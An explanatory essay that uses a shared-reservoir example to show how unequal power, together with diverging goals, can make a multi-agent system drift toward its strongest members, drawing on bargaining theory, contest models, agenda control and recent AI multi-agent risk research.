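# How unequal power can turn a multi-agent system toward the goals of its strongest members

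## The claim, and what its terms mean

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that have their own goals, choose their own actions, and affect one another's results. Examples include farmers who draw water from the same river, firms in a market, states under a treaty, and computer programs that trade for their owners. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as an entity that perceives its environment and acts on it to achieve its goals, which is the usual definition in artificial intelligence (AI). This definition covers people, firms and states as well as software.

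The members of multi-agent systems are rarely equally strong. If they also want different things, the system's results may come to serve its strongest members, even when nobody breaks a rule and every agent works as designed. Political writers have discussed unequal power since Plato, and in the 1950s and 1960s American political scientists tried to define power exactly and find out who held it in particular towns. AI researchers took up the subject much later, as AI agents began to act for people and firms with very different resources.

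The argument runs as follows:

1. The agents' goals diverge.
2. Power over the system's results is unequal.
3. The powerful agents use their power for their own goals.
4. Nothing offsets that use, whether a rule, a rival or an alliance of the weaker agents.
5. So the results move toward the goals of the powerful and away from the goals of the others.

Goal divergence is how differently the powerful and the weaker agents rank the possible results. Drift is the system's movement over time toward the goals of its strongest members.

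The four premises are all empirical, so only observation can settle which of them hold in a given system. The conclusion adds little to them, because if an agent can change the results, does so in its own favour, and nobody undoes the change, the results have changed in its favour. Anyone who doubts that a given system will drift must therefore doubt one of the premises. The two most open to doubt are that powerful agents act selfishly and that nothing offsets their influence. Parents and teachers, for example, hold a good deal of power over children and are supposed to use it for the children's benefit. Weaker agents can also form a countervailing coalition, acting together to limit a stronger one.

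Diverging goals are easier to assume, at least among people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two humans rarely share exactly the same objectives. Even teammates who want to win the match may each want to score the winning point. A developer can more easily give several AI agents the same goal, but agents that work for different owners can share a task and still have quite different goals. Carichon and colleagues imagine AI agents that deliver medical aid after an earthquake for a charity, two national governments and a logistics company. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep its costs down.

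### A reservoir and five farms

Suppose five farmers share a reservoir. Farmer A runs a large farm, and the other four run small ones. Every spring they settle what share of the water to release in June, and the rest stays behind the dam until August. Farmer A grows a late crop and wants to release only 20 percent in June. The other four grow early vegetables and want to release 80 percent.

Suppose further that the decision comes out as a weighted average of what the farms want. If every farm counts equally, A has a weight of 0.2, the small farms have 0.8 between them, and the June release is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 68 percent. If A's weight is 0.6, the release is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44 percent. In general, when A's weight is *w*, A's power shifts the release by

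(*w* − 0.2) × (80 − 20) percentage points.

The first bracket measures how unequal the power is, and the second measures how far the goals diverge. Because the two are multiplied, the shift is zero when either is zero. If A also grew early vegetables and wanted 80 percent, it could dictate the schedule and its neighbours would still get their first choice. They might suffer in other ways, for instance if A misjudged the weather and nobody could overrule it, but that would be A's error, not drift. With the goals as they stand, drift would occur if A's weight rose from 0.2 to 0.6 over ten seasons and the June release fell from 68 to 44 percent, although none of the farms had changed its mind about what to grow.

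Real groups seldom average their wishes. A majority vote with one vote per farm would release 80 percent, and A's wishes would have no effect. The formula shows only how divergence and inequality combine, not how A might get its extra weight. Farm A could threaten to cut the others off, choose what the farms vote on, run the only weather forecast in the valley, or own the only pump.

### Power to and power over

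"Power to" is the ability to bring about results, while "power over" is the ability to make another agent act, choose or believe otherwise than it would have. A large farm has the power to grow more than a small one, but that alone gives it no power over its neighbours. Five farms that build a dam together increase what all of them have the power to do. The argument about drift concerns power over others, although the same possession often supplies both kinds. For example, a farmer who owns a pump can water their own fields and make the neighbours wait for water.

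In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, turned the idea of power over others into a quantity. In his account A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He measures the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

*M* = P(B does *x*, given that A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, given that A does not do *w*).

Dahl illustrates this with a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so the professor's power over Jones in this matter is 0.98. If the threat made no difference, *M* would be zero and the professor would have no power over Jones. *M* does not depend on what A intends, and it can be negative, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably send his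 son off swimming.

Dahl also explains why such numbers can't produce a single ranking of the powerful. A professor can bring ten reluctant students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can keep about half of the students who park near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thinks we can't say which of them has more power, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people who respond and the change in probability into one scale. Concentration of power is a state in which one agent, or a few, hold most of the power over the system's results. Anyone who claims that power is concentrated likewise needs to specify which results they mean, because Farm A may decide when the water flows but have no say in the price of vegetables.

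### Four forms of power over others

An agent can have power over others through force, control of the agenda, influence over their beliefs, or its position. This list combines ideas from several writers who were partly arguing with one another.

Coercive power works through force, punishment or the threat of them. Farm A uses it when it threatens to close its neighbours' sluices unless they agree to a late release. Dahl is the main source on open contests of this sort, in which the parties openly disagree about a decision and one side prevails. He and his colleagues studied whose stated preferences won on the key issues in New Haven. Different groups won on different issues, and the researchers concluded that no single elite ran the city. Dahl's own notion of power is wider than coercion because it includes promises. For example, a president who offers judgeships to key senators may save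 his veto without threatening anyone.

Agenda control is power over which options come to a decision, in what order, and against what default. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that political scientists of Dahl's school saw only the power exercised in open decisions. A group that keeps a grievance from reaching the council has won, but its win won't appear in any record of votes. Suppose that A chairs the farms' meeting and offers a choice between releasing 20 percent in June and releasing 40. The small farms outvote A by four to one and get half of what they wanted. An observer who counted only votes would record a defeat for A, even though A kept the larger release they wanted off the agenda.

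Ideological power is power over what other agents believe or want. The social theorist Steven Lukes added it to the other two, arguing that the surest way to prevail in a conflict is to keep it from arising. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, take an example from the journalist Thomas Frank's account of Kansas. Republican politicians presented the repeal of the American estate tax as help for small farmers, although farm property was only a tiny part of what the tax fell on and the very rich stood to gain most. In the valley, A runs the only forecast and predicts a dry August every year, and the small farms come to want the water held back. This form of power is the hardest to establish, because quiet neighbours may have adopted A's view, limited their wishes to what seems possible, or be pretending to agree to stay out of trouble. Anyone who says that people want the wrong thing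 must also claim to know what is good for them. Lukes and Haglund partly accept this difficulty, since they hold that every conception of power carries a moral and political viewpoint.

Structural power comes from an agent's position, because others depend on it and adapt to it without any order or threat. Lukes and Haglund, following the political philosopher Brian Barry, give the example of business owners in a capitalist democracy. A government's chances at the next election depend heavily on the economy, and so on what the owners do with their money. Politicians therefore take care not to alarm the owners, who constrain policy simply by going about their business. Farm A has the same kind of power if it owns the only pump and runs it in August, when its own crop needs water, and its neighbours see this and plant later. Some theorists, including Keith Dowding, insist that only agents have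 power, not structures. The definition used here is consistent with this view to the extent that the power belongs to A, whatever its source. No sharp line separates the forms of power, and A begins to coerce its neighbours once it mentions that the pump might break down next June.

### How unequal power can become

Bodily strength gives an individual human only limited power, because a handful of weaker people can overpower the strongest one. Anyone who wants to control a large group therefore needs the cooperation of many of its members. States have no such limit. The armed forces of the United States or China exceed Singapore's many times over, and a state that conquers another gains the use of its land, industry and population, whereas a person who kills a neighbour does not gain the neighbour's skills. Firms can grow in wealth without any natural limit, and AI systems can perhaps do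 the same in memory and computing power, so states, firms and AI systems may be able to dominate where individual humans would have to cooperate.

This states the problem very directly, but it rests on an analogy: states have a long record of conquest, while for AI systems the claim is a projection. It is also mainly about how unequal power can get, and much less about whether anything offsets the inequality. Many societies have deliberately built offsets, such as a government monopoly on force, progressive taxes, antitrust laws, and one vote for each citizen.

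In AI research, the nearest established term is agentic inequality. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, use it for the differences in power and outcomes that can arise when some people or organisations have AI agents and others have none, or have fewer or worse ones. They distinguish it from older gaps in technology because a user with many agents resembles an employer with a workforce more than a person with a better tool, and because agents can compete directly with one another, for example when they bargain for their owners. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the worse-equipped agent predictably loses such negotiations. But Sharp and colleagues do not treat a widening gap as inevitable. Several modest agents with different skills may outperform one advanced agent, and if capable agents become cheap, a small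 farm could have expert advice and representation that only a large one can afford today. Agentic inequality describes who holds power and who fares well, whereas drift also requires that the stronger agents have different goals from the weaker ones and achieve them at the weaker ones' expense.

### Why drift is a separate failure

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three modes. One is miscoordination, in which agents with the same objective fail to coordinate their actions. The farms would miscoordinate if all five wanted to release 80 percent in June but opened their gates on different days and flooded the canal. Drift cannot arise in that case because it requires agents with different goals.

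Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier. An outcome lies on the frontier if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If the farms quarrel over the schedule until the dam decays and the water leaks away, the result is conflict because all five could do better. A June release of 44 percent wastes nothing. A larger release would help the small farms and hurt A, and a smaller one would do the reverse, so 44 percent lies on the frontier, as does every other share from 20 to 80. A system can therefore drift all the way to what A wants without conflict in this sense. Drift and conflict do overlap where power is coercive, and Hammond and colleagues count coercion and extortion as instances of conflict. Everybody loses if A carries out its threat to shut the sluices and the water goes to waste, but if the threat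 succeeds, A never has to carry it out, and there may be no waste.

Collusion, the remaining mode, is unwanted cooperation between agents, typically in secret and at the expense of a third party. Two farms that agree to under-report how much water they draw are colluding. Farm A, however, can own a pump without an accomplice and use it openly.

Hammond and colleagues do include agentic inequality in their scheme, but as an implication of multi-agent risks for AI ethics rather than as a failure mode. They also warn that alignment is not enough, because AI agents that each faithfully serve their own user can still produce disastrous results together. Carichon and colleagues come closer to describing drift when they caution that agents pursuing a common task efficiently may end up aligned with the values of a single dominant entity. Their position paper draws this warning from studies of human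 groups and reports no experiment on AI agents to support it.

### What would count as evidence

A strong agent can get what it wants without drift. Barry distinguished power, which grows with the amount of opposition an agent can overcome, from luck, which he defined as the probability of getting what you want without trying. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Similarly, if the small farms have switched to late crops for their own reasons, the August water suits A by luck. Observing who obeys whom also doesn't establish who has power. Dahl describes a company whose top officials immediately carry out the policies its president announces, but an investigator then learns that every policy came from the head of the sales department.

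Dowding went further than Barry and spoke of systematic luck. In his view, capitalists often get their way without acting because of how society is arranged, and they also have power if, and only if, they can respond when someone challenges their interests. Lukes and Haglund answer that a single match between interests and results may be luck, but that chance alone cannot plausibly explain a match that lasts for decades. They point to Scandinavia, which is also capitalist but where political choices produced a different distribution of income and welfare. This is the right kind of comparison, although countries differ in many ways besides the power of business.

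Evidence for drift must therefore show that the result would have been different if power had been equal, which requires defining "equal." If each farm has one share of influence, the June release should be 68 percent. If influence goes by acreage and A owns half the land, it should be 50 percent. A release of 44 percent is 24 points below the first benchmark but only 6 below the second, so the size of the drift is unclear unless the study states which one it uses. The researcher also needs to know what the weaker agents wanted before the stronger one could persuade them. Otherwise, if a forecast has already led the small farms to favor late planting, the farms' goals will look alike and the data won't show the drift.

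Structural power requires still more care, because Dahl's measure compares what happens when A acts with what happens when it does not. If the neighbours plant late merely because they know A owns the pump, A may have done nothing that year for an observer to compare. The observer would instead have to change A's position, for example by giving the small farms their own pump, and see which month they plant in.

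## Models of coercion: threats, bargaining and fighting

When Farm A threatens to close its neighbours' sluices, the threat's effect depends on what the neighbours expect to happen if they refuse. Economists quantify this as the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. In the standard bargaining model, the disagreement point shapes the result even when the parties reach an agreement.

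### How the disagreement point enters the bargain

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how. He assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. Rather than model their haggling, he listed conditions that their agreement should satisfy:

- No other available agreement would be better for both.
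- If the two parties' situations are mirror images, both gain the same amount.
- If some options disappear but the one they would have chosen remains, they still choose it.

The units used to measure each party's satisfaction must not matter either. The only agreement that meets all these conditions is the one with the largest product of the two parties' gains, where a gain is what a party gets above its disagreement point.

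Suppose the four small farms bargain as one party, S, and that A and S have 10 units of water to divide. If talks fail, A gets the equivalent of *d*<sub>A</sub> units and S gets *d*<sub>S</sub>. When A's share is *x*, the product of the gains is (*x* − *d*<sub>A</sub>)(10 − *x* − *d*<sub>S</sub>). The two gains always add up to the same total, so their product is largest when they are equal, which gives

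*x* = (10 + *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>S</sub>) / 2.

If both disagreement points are zero, A and S get 5 units each. If A has a well that would supply 4 units without an agreement, while S would have nothing, A gets 7 and S gets 3. Each side gains 3 units by agreeing, and neither is the better bargainer, but A ends up with more than twice as much water as S.

The well harms nobody, so A's 7 units reflect a better fallback and no coercion. Now suppose A threatens that, if the small farms refuse its terms, it will shut the sluices that carry their other water. That would leave them 2 units worse off than having nothing from the reservoir, so *d*<sub>S</sub> falls to −2. The threat raises A's share by one unit, to (10 + 4 + 2)/2 = 8. The small farms accept the remaining 2 units because the alternative is a loss of 2, and A leaves the sluices open.

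The equal split of gains depends on each side valuing water in proportion to its amount, as people roughly do with small sums of money. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can only barter, and Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale of satisfaction and Jack gains 5 on his, but the scales are arbitrary, so these numbers do not show that Bill did better. We can therefore use the formula to work out how much water A's power brings it, but not how much happier A is than its neighbours.

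### Choosing threats

In the 1950 model, the disagreement point is given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations involving threats. The economists Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the extended model as a two-stage game. Each party first independently chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, and the two choices determine the disagreement point. The parties then divide the gains by the 1950 rule.

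In the water example, A wants *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>S</sub> to be as large as possible and S wants it to be as small as possible. S can make threats too. Suppose it can let a shared canal silt up, which would cost A 3 units and S itself 1. A's share of the 10 units then depends on both threats:

| | S threatens nothing | S threatens to let the canal silt up |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens nothing | 7 | 6 |
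| A threatens to shut the sluices | 8 | 7 |

A and S each do better by making their threat, whatever the other does. If both make their threats, A gets 7 units, the same as if neither had. A counter-threat is therefore one thing that can offset a strong agent's power, even if nobody touches the sluices or the canal.

The example treats the four small farms as a single party, which they may not be. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, extend Nash's approach to larger groups in which any coalition of members can threaten to act on its own. The division then depends on what the small farms could secure together as well as what each could secure alone. If they could jointly dig a well that supplied 4 units, their disagreement point would equal A's and the division would return to 5 and 5. A coalition against a stronger party can therefore help its members even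 if it never acts.

So far we have assumed that A loses nothing by carrying out its threat. If shutting the sluices would also make A lose *c* units, for example because its own fields flood, its disagreement point falls by *c* and its share is 8 − *c*/2 when S makes no counter-threat. The threat then improves A's bargain only if A would lose less than the 2 units S would lose. This calculation assumes that A would really shut the sluices if talks failed.

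### When a threat is credible

Once talks have failed, A has lost the deal, and shutting the sluices would only add to its losses. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, saw this as the central difficulty with threats. Someone who threatens mutual harm usually has no reason to carry it out, either before or after the other side refuses, but does have a reason to commit to carrying it out, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out.

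Schelling describes several ways to commit to a threat. The threatener can stake its reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or delegate the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. Farm A could deposit a bond with a bank, to be forfeited if A backs down. If the bond is worth more than the damage to A's own fields, shutting the sluices becomes cheaper than backing down. The small farms know this, so whether A shuts the sluices now depends on whether they give in.

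A commitment also changes how much the threatener's own losses matter. Schelling notes that a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat may work if the other driver believes it. *Credible Commitments* likewise rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt its target more than the party who carries it out. In the calculation above, A gained only if its threat hurt S more, because Nash's parties go on to divide the gains between them and A's losses weaken its position. Schelling's threatener, by contrast, commits to a demand as well as a threat. If A has bound itself to take 9 units or shut the sluices, S can only choose between getting 1 unit and losing 2, regardless of what A would lose.

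Schelling also disputes the idea that bargaining power belongs to whoever has more money or arms. A man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets ten dollars is more likely to get them if his eyes are bloodshot. A government too weak to collect its taxes may receive aid that a stronger one would not. The weaker party benefits in these cases because it visibly cannot do otherwise. But size can also help with commitment. Schelling compares a union that negotiates with many employers to a management that has one plant and deals with one union. Only the union can say that a concession here would hurt it in its other negotiations. Farm A could make the same claim if it bargained separately with four neighbours who each bargained only with A.

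The weaker side can sometimes commit first. Schelling's example is a police officer who writes a car's number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver, which makes any threat by the driver pointless. The small farms could similarly sign contracts to deliver June vegetables, with heavy penalties, before A announces anything. But A may have already committed itself, in which case the sluices close and the crops fail. Hammond and colleagues include this sort of risk for AI agents when they list mistaken commitments alongside threats and extortion, and they suggest research on limiting the power to commit.

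People may also carry out threats because they are angry. *Credible Threats (2025)* analyses a game in which the first player stays out or comes in, and if they come in, the second player either shares or punishes. If the second player expected the first to stay out, they are frustrated when the first comes in, and then prefer punishing to sharing. When both players take the second player's threat to punish seriously, the second player expects it to work and will be angrier if it fails, so stating the threat can make it credible without a contract or a bond. The argument depends on emotions, so it has little relevance to agents that have none.

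### Threats in repeated bargaining

Farms that share a reservoir meet again every year, and this repetition gives A another reason to follow through. In Abreu and Pearce's model, two parties bargain over many periods. Each chooses a demand and an action to take while it waits for agreement. Either party may, with a small probability, be a stubborn type that never lowers its demand, and a party that isn't stubborn can pretend to be. Each side then holds out, hoping the other will give in.

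The longer A holds out, the more likely S thinks it that A really is stubborn. In the simplest version of the model, A's reputation for stubbornness grows at the rate

λ<sub>A</sub> = *r* × (what A offers S − what S gets while waiting) / (what S demands − what A offers S),

where *r* is the interest rate, and S's reputation grows at the corresponding rate λ<sub>S</sub>. The side with the higher rate has the advantage. If the chance of real stubbornness is tiny, even a small difference in the rates makes the slower side almost certain to concede at the start.

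Suppose A demands 8 of the 10 units each season and S demands 3. While they wait, A gets 4 units from its well and S gets nothing. A's reputation grows at a rate of *r* × (2 − 0)/(3 − 2) = 2*r*, and S's at *r* × (7 − 4)/(8 − 7) = 3*r*. S has the advantage, so A's demand is too high. If A shuts the sluices during the wait, S gets −2 each season and A's rate rises to 4*r*, so S gives way instead. A therefore gains by hurting S during the wait, as long as it does not hurt itself too much. A party's reputation also grows faster when it demands less, which is why A does not ask for everything.

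Abreu and Pearce prove that, as the chance of stubborn types shrinks toward zero, both parties' outcomes approach those of Nash's 1953 model. The result also holds when stubborn types change their demands over time or react to the other side's actions. Their later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), concludes that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated bargaining than in Nash's one-off game.

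The proof assumes that contracts bind both parties. Without such contracts, A cannot guarantee S any particular share of next year's water, and many divisions remain possible. The prediction is therefore more reliable for firms that can go to court than for states with no common enforcer.

### Coercion without visible force

An observer who counted closed sluices for ten seasons would find none, whether A got 7 units without threats or 8 with them. Most recorded closures would come from failed threats, because a successful threat does not have to be carried out. The count would also rise if the small farms began to resist and fall if they gave up hope, although A's power over them might not change. Barry's account of power allows for this, as Lukes and Haglund note, because the opposition an agent could overcome may never arise.

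A count of violent incidents can also miss coercion in elections. *Vote or fight* models an incumbent party and an opposition that can settle who governs by voting or by force. If both are willing to fight, they fight. If neither is, they vote and the loser accepts the result. If only the incumbent is willing to fight, the opposition concedes and one party dominates. The count would be zero in both of the last two cases, even though the opposition concedes in the second because the incumbent is willing to fight.

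As with A's pump, a researcher who wanted to detect the coercion would have to change A's position, for example by fitting the sluices with locks that A cannot open. If A's share then fell from 8 units to 7, the threat had been worth one unit to A, whether or not A ever stated it.

### Fighting and decisiveness

Sometimes threats fail and the parties fight, or fight without bargaining at all. Economists then use a contest function, which turns the resources each side commits into a chance of winning. If A commits *R*<sub>A</sub> and S commits *R*<sub>S</sub>, a common version gives A's chance as

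*p*<sub>A</sub> = *R*<sub>A</sub><sup>*k*</sup> / (*R*<sub>A</sub><sup>*k*</sup> + *R*<sub>S</sub><sup>*k*</sup>).

*Economics of Conflict* compares the role of such functions in conflict theory to that of production functions in production theory. The exponent *k*, called the decisiveness parameter, measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects the chance of winning. Suppose A commits three times as much as S. When *k* = 0, resources make no difference and each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. A's chance is 75 percent when *k* = 1, 90 percent when *k* = 2 and almost 99 percent when *k* = 4. If what they are fighting over can be divided, *p*<sub>A</sub> can also stand for the share that A takes.

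This version depends only on the ratio of the two commitments, so 30 against 10 gives the same odds as 3 against 1. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes on game theory, also describes a version that depends on the difference between the commitments, in which 30 against 10 gives far more lopsided odds than 3 against 1. In the ratio version, any effort beats an opponent who makes none, so neither peace nor complete submission is stable. Both can be stable in the difference version, which makes it the better model of a weak party that gives up without a fight.

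### The paradox of power

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that the poorer side in a conflict often improves its relative position rather than falling further behind, because it has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. The richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough.

The reason is easiest to see when both sides divide their resources between producing and fighting, and then fight over everything they have produced. The pot is worth the same to both of them, but A's output makes up most of it. S therefore gives up little by producing less and can gain a good deal by fighting more. Suppose A has 80 units of resources and S has 20, each unit yields one unit of output if its owner doesn't spend it on fighting, and the contest function gives each side's share of the pot. If each side chooses its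 best response to the other, the results are:

| Decisiveness | A spends on fighting | S spends on fighting | A ends with | S ends with | A's income as a multiple of S's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fighting | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 4.0 |
| *k* = 1 | 24.7 | 20 | 30.6 | 24.7 | 1.2 |
| *k* = 2 | 30.3 | 20 | 34.6 | 15.1 | 2.3 |
| *k* = 4 | 30.6 | 20 | 41.8 | 7.6 | 5.5 |

S spends everything it has on fighting in all three contests, while A spends less than two-fifths. When *k* = 1, S ends up better off than it would have been in peace. When *k* = 2, S narrows the gap but ends up poorer than before. When *k* = 4, the gap is wider than at the start, and the paradox disappears. Fighting also consumes about half of what the two sides could have produced. These figures are for one-off contests and don't show how an advantage might build up over many rounds.

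Decisiveness is only one of the conditions. In an example from the lecture notes, two sides with equal fighting skill contest an outside prize, such as a new water source, with *k* = 1. Each side spends a quarter of the prize's value, regardless of its own wealth. If the source is worth 10 units, each side spends 2.5, has an even chance of winning, and gains 2.5 units on average. If A starts with 30 units and S with 5, the ratio of their average wealth falls from 6 to 4.3, but the difference stays at 25 units.

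The two sides' gains stop being equal if the poorer side cannot afford to spend a quarter of the prize. If S has only 0.9 units, it spends them all, A spends 2.1, and A wins 70 percent of the time. A then gains 4.9 units on average and S gains 2.1, although S gains more relative to its starting wealth. If neither side can afford a quarter of the prize, both spend everything and their gains are proportional to their wealth, so the ratio of their wealth doesn't change.

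The equal rewards also depend on the assumption that money doesn't buy better fighters. Suppose A's fighters are so much better that equal spending gives it three-to-one odds of winning. Its average gain is then nine times S's, and the initial wealth gap of six to one widens slightly to 6.3 to one. The lecture notes acknowledge that the paradox follows almost directly from treating skill as independent of wealth. In practice, a richer side can often buy better weapons, training or lawyers, so treating the two as independent is probably the weakest assumption in the argument.

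Members of a group can also fight among themselves. *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups* (Hausken, 2012) models strong and weak fighters who sort themselves into groups, then compete within and between them. In its version of the paradox, all the strong fighters are in a small group and all the weak ones are in a large group. This requires conflict to be decisive inside the small group and indecisive inside the large one, with decisiveness between the groups falling within a certain range. Hausken describes the opposite pattern as more common.

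Hirshleifer suggested that the paradox helps explain why political struggles redistribute income from the rich to the poor. This can happen without open conflict, because the expected result of a fight can serve as the disagreement point in a bargain. If A and S from the table agreed not to fight, they would have 100 units to divide. Nash's formula gives A (100 + 30.6 − 24.7)/2, or about 53 units, when *k* = 1, and about 67 when *k* = 4. A peaceful settlement favors A more when conflict is more decisive, but even at *k* = 4 A gets less than the 80 units it would keep if nobody could seize its output. The settlement also needs an enforcer, since in this model either side could take the whole pot with a small force once the other had disarmed.

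## Models of agenda control: who decides what is voted on

A farm that controls the agenda can get its way without threatening anyone, and it may not need a vote. Suppose a committee of three small farms, B, C and D, can afford one repair this year, to the dam, the canal or the road. Farm A chairs the committee and has no vote, but it decides the order in which the committee votes on the options.

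### A cycle of majorities

The three farms rank the repairs as follows:

- B: dam, canal, road
- C: canal, road, dam
- D: road, dam, canal

B and D prefer the dam to the canal, B and C prefer the canal to the road, and C and D prefer the road to the dam. Each repair therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. This pattern is a Condorcet cycle, after the French philosopher who discovered it. If the committee first votes on two of the repairs and then pits the winner against the third, the third always wins:

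| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal or road | Canal | Canal or dam | Dam |
| Dam or road | Road | Road or canal | Canal |
| Dam or canal | Dam | Dam or road | Road |

An agent that sets the voting order can get its favourite option chosen by putting it last. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) shows that this depends on majority preferences forming a cycle. If one option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, it wins wherever it comes in the order.

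The chair can even obtain an option that all the voters consider worse than another. Suppose A's own company offers to repair the road at a higher price, and every farm ranks this offer just below the ordinary repair. A first puts the ordinary repair to a vote against the canal, and the canal wins. The dam then beats the canal, and A's offer beats the dam with the votes of C and D. The farms would all have chosen the ordinary repair over A's offer, but they never vote on that pair. The example is one of Miller's, with projects in place of letters.

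### Take it or leave it

A chair can also gain when there is no cycle, provided nobody else can make proposals. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an agenda setter who makes one proposal, which the voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a default takes effect. Their typical setter is a school superintendent who puts a budget to local voters and wants a larger budget than most of them do.

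Suppose all five farms vote on how much water to release in August, from 0 to 10 units. The small farms now grow a mix of crops and want 3, 4, 5 and 7 units, while A wants 10. Each farm prefers the level closer to its ideal and votes yes if the proposal and the default are equally close. The farm that wants 5 is the median farm. If any farm could make proposals, 5 would win, because three farms prefer it to any lower level and three prefer it to any higher one.

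But only A can make a proposal. If the default is 2, the median farm accepts anything up to 8, because 8 and 2 are both 3 units from its ideal. The farm that wants 7 also prefers 8 to 2, so with its own vote A has a majority. The results for several defaults are:

| Default | Highest level A can pass | Final release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |

When the default *d* is 5 or less, A can pass 10 − *d*, so a bad default gives power to whoever makes the proposal. The default plays the same role as the disagreement point in bargaining. In Nash's formula, A gained half a unit for each unit taken off the small farms' fallback, but here A gains a full unit for each unit the default drops, and the median farm gains nothing from the vote.

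Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that proposes to replace an old bridge. In their model, voters approve a more expensive bridge when the old one is worse. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a new one so expensive that all of them would have preferred a cheaper one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, suggests that if a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the state of the old one.

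Romer and Rosenthal used the same reasoning to warn that zero-base budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress, might strengthen agencies whose work legislators would not want to lose. The reform was meant to cut wasteful spending by requiring agencies to justify their whole budgets from zero every few years. But an agency that controls the proposal can ask for more when the alternative is no budget at all. In the valley, a rule that releases 5 units whenever a vote fails would protect the median farm better than one that releases nothing until the farms agree.

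The model assumes that the setter knows what every voter wants, that there is only one vote, and that voters do not form coalitions. Rosenthal (2012) later acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model imposes an "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A setter that had to guess the median farm's ideal might ask for less than 8 to avoid ending up with 2. Voters may also be unsure what the setter wants. Lupia (1992) models referendums in which such voters may learn something from the cost of getting a proposal on the ballot or from a credible endorsement.

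### McKelvey's theorem

The possible August releases lie on a single line. If the farms also have to decide how much to spend on the dam, their options have two dimensions, and usually no option beats all the others. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that a chair can then lead the voters from any option to any other through a series of majority votes.

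The 1976 proof assumes that each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. It also assumes that every option can be beaten by some other option. With an odd number of voters in two dimensions, an option is unbeaten only if it lies on every median line, meaning every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. This requires the ideal points to be unusually symmetrical. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the theorem to a much wider range of preferences.

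Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, set out what else the chair needs before the theorem gives it complete control:

- It must know every voter's preferences.
- Voters must support a proposal even if they only barely prefer it.
- They must judge each vote on its own and not look ahead.
- The chair must be free to choose the order of the votes.
- It must be free to make as many proposals as it likes, however much they differ.

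The division of a fixed amount of water gives a simple example. B, C and D have 4 units each, and A, which still has no vote, has none. A makes three proposals in turn:

| | A | B | C | D | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| First proposal | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | B and C |
| Second proposal | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | B and D |
| Third proposal | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | C and D |

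Two of the three farms gain in each round, but all three end up with less than they started with. A farm that loses one round will accept very little in exchange for its vote in the next.

### Voters who look ahead

Real farmers would probably notice where the agenda was leading by the second proposal. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1981) examines what majorities choose when everyone acts strategically. In the 1984 published version, the chair announces the whole agenda in advance and the voters work out where each vote will lead. The chair then cannot obtain any option that the default covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats.

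In the repair example, the ordinary road repair covers the offer from A's company, because all three farms prefer it to A's offer and it also beats the dam, the only option A's offer beats. So if the ordinary repair is the default, A cannot get the contract for its company. If A's second choice is the dam, it can get the dam chosen by announcing a vote between the dam and the ordinary repair, followed by a vote between the winner and the canal. The farms know the canal would beat the ordinary repair but lose to the dam, so the first vote is effectively a choice between the dam and the canal. D therefore votes for the dam, although it would rather have the ordinary repair, and the dam wins.

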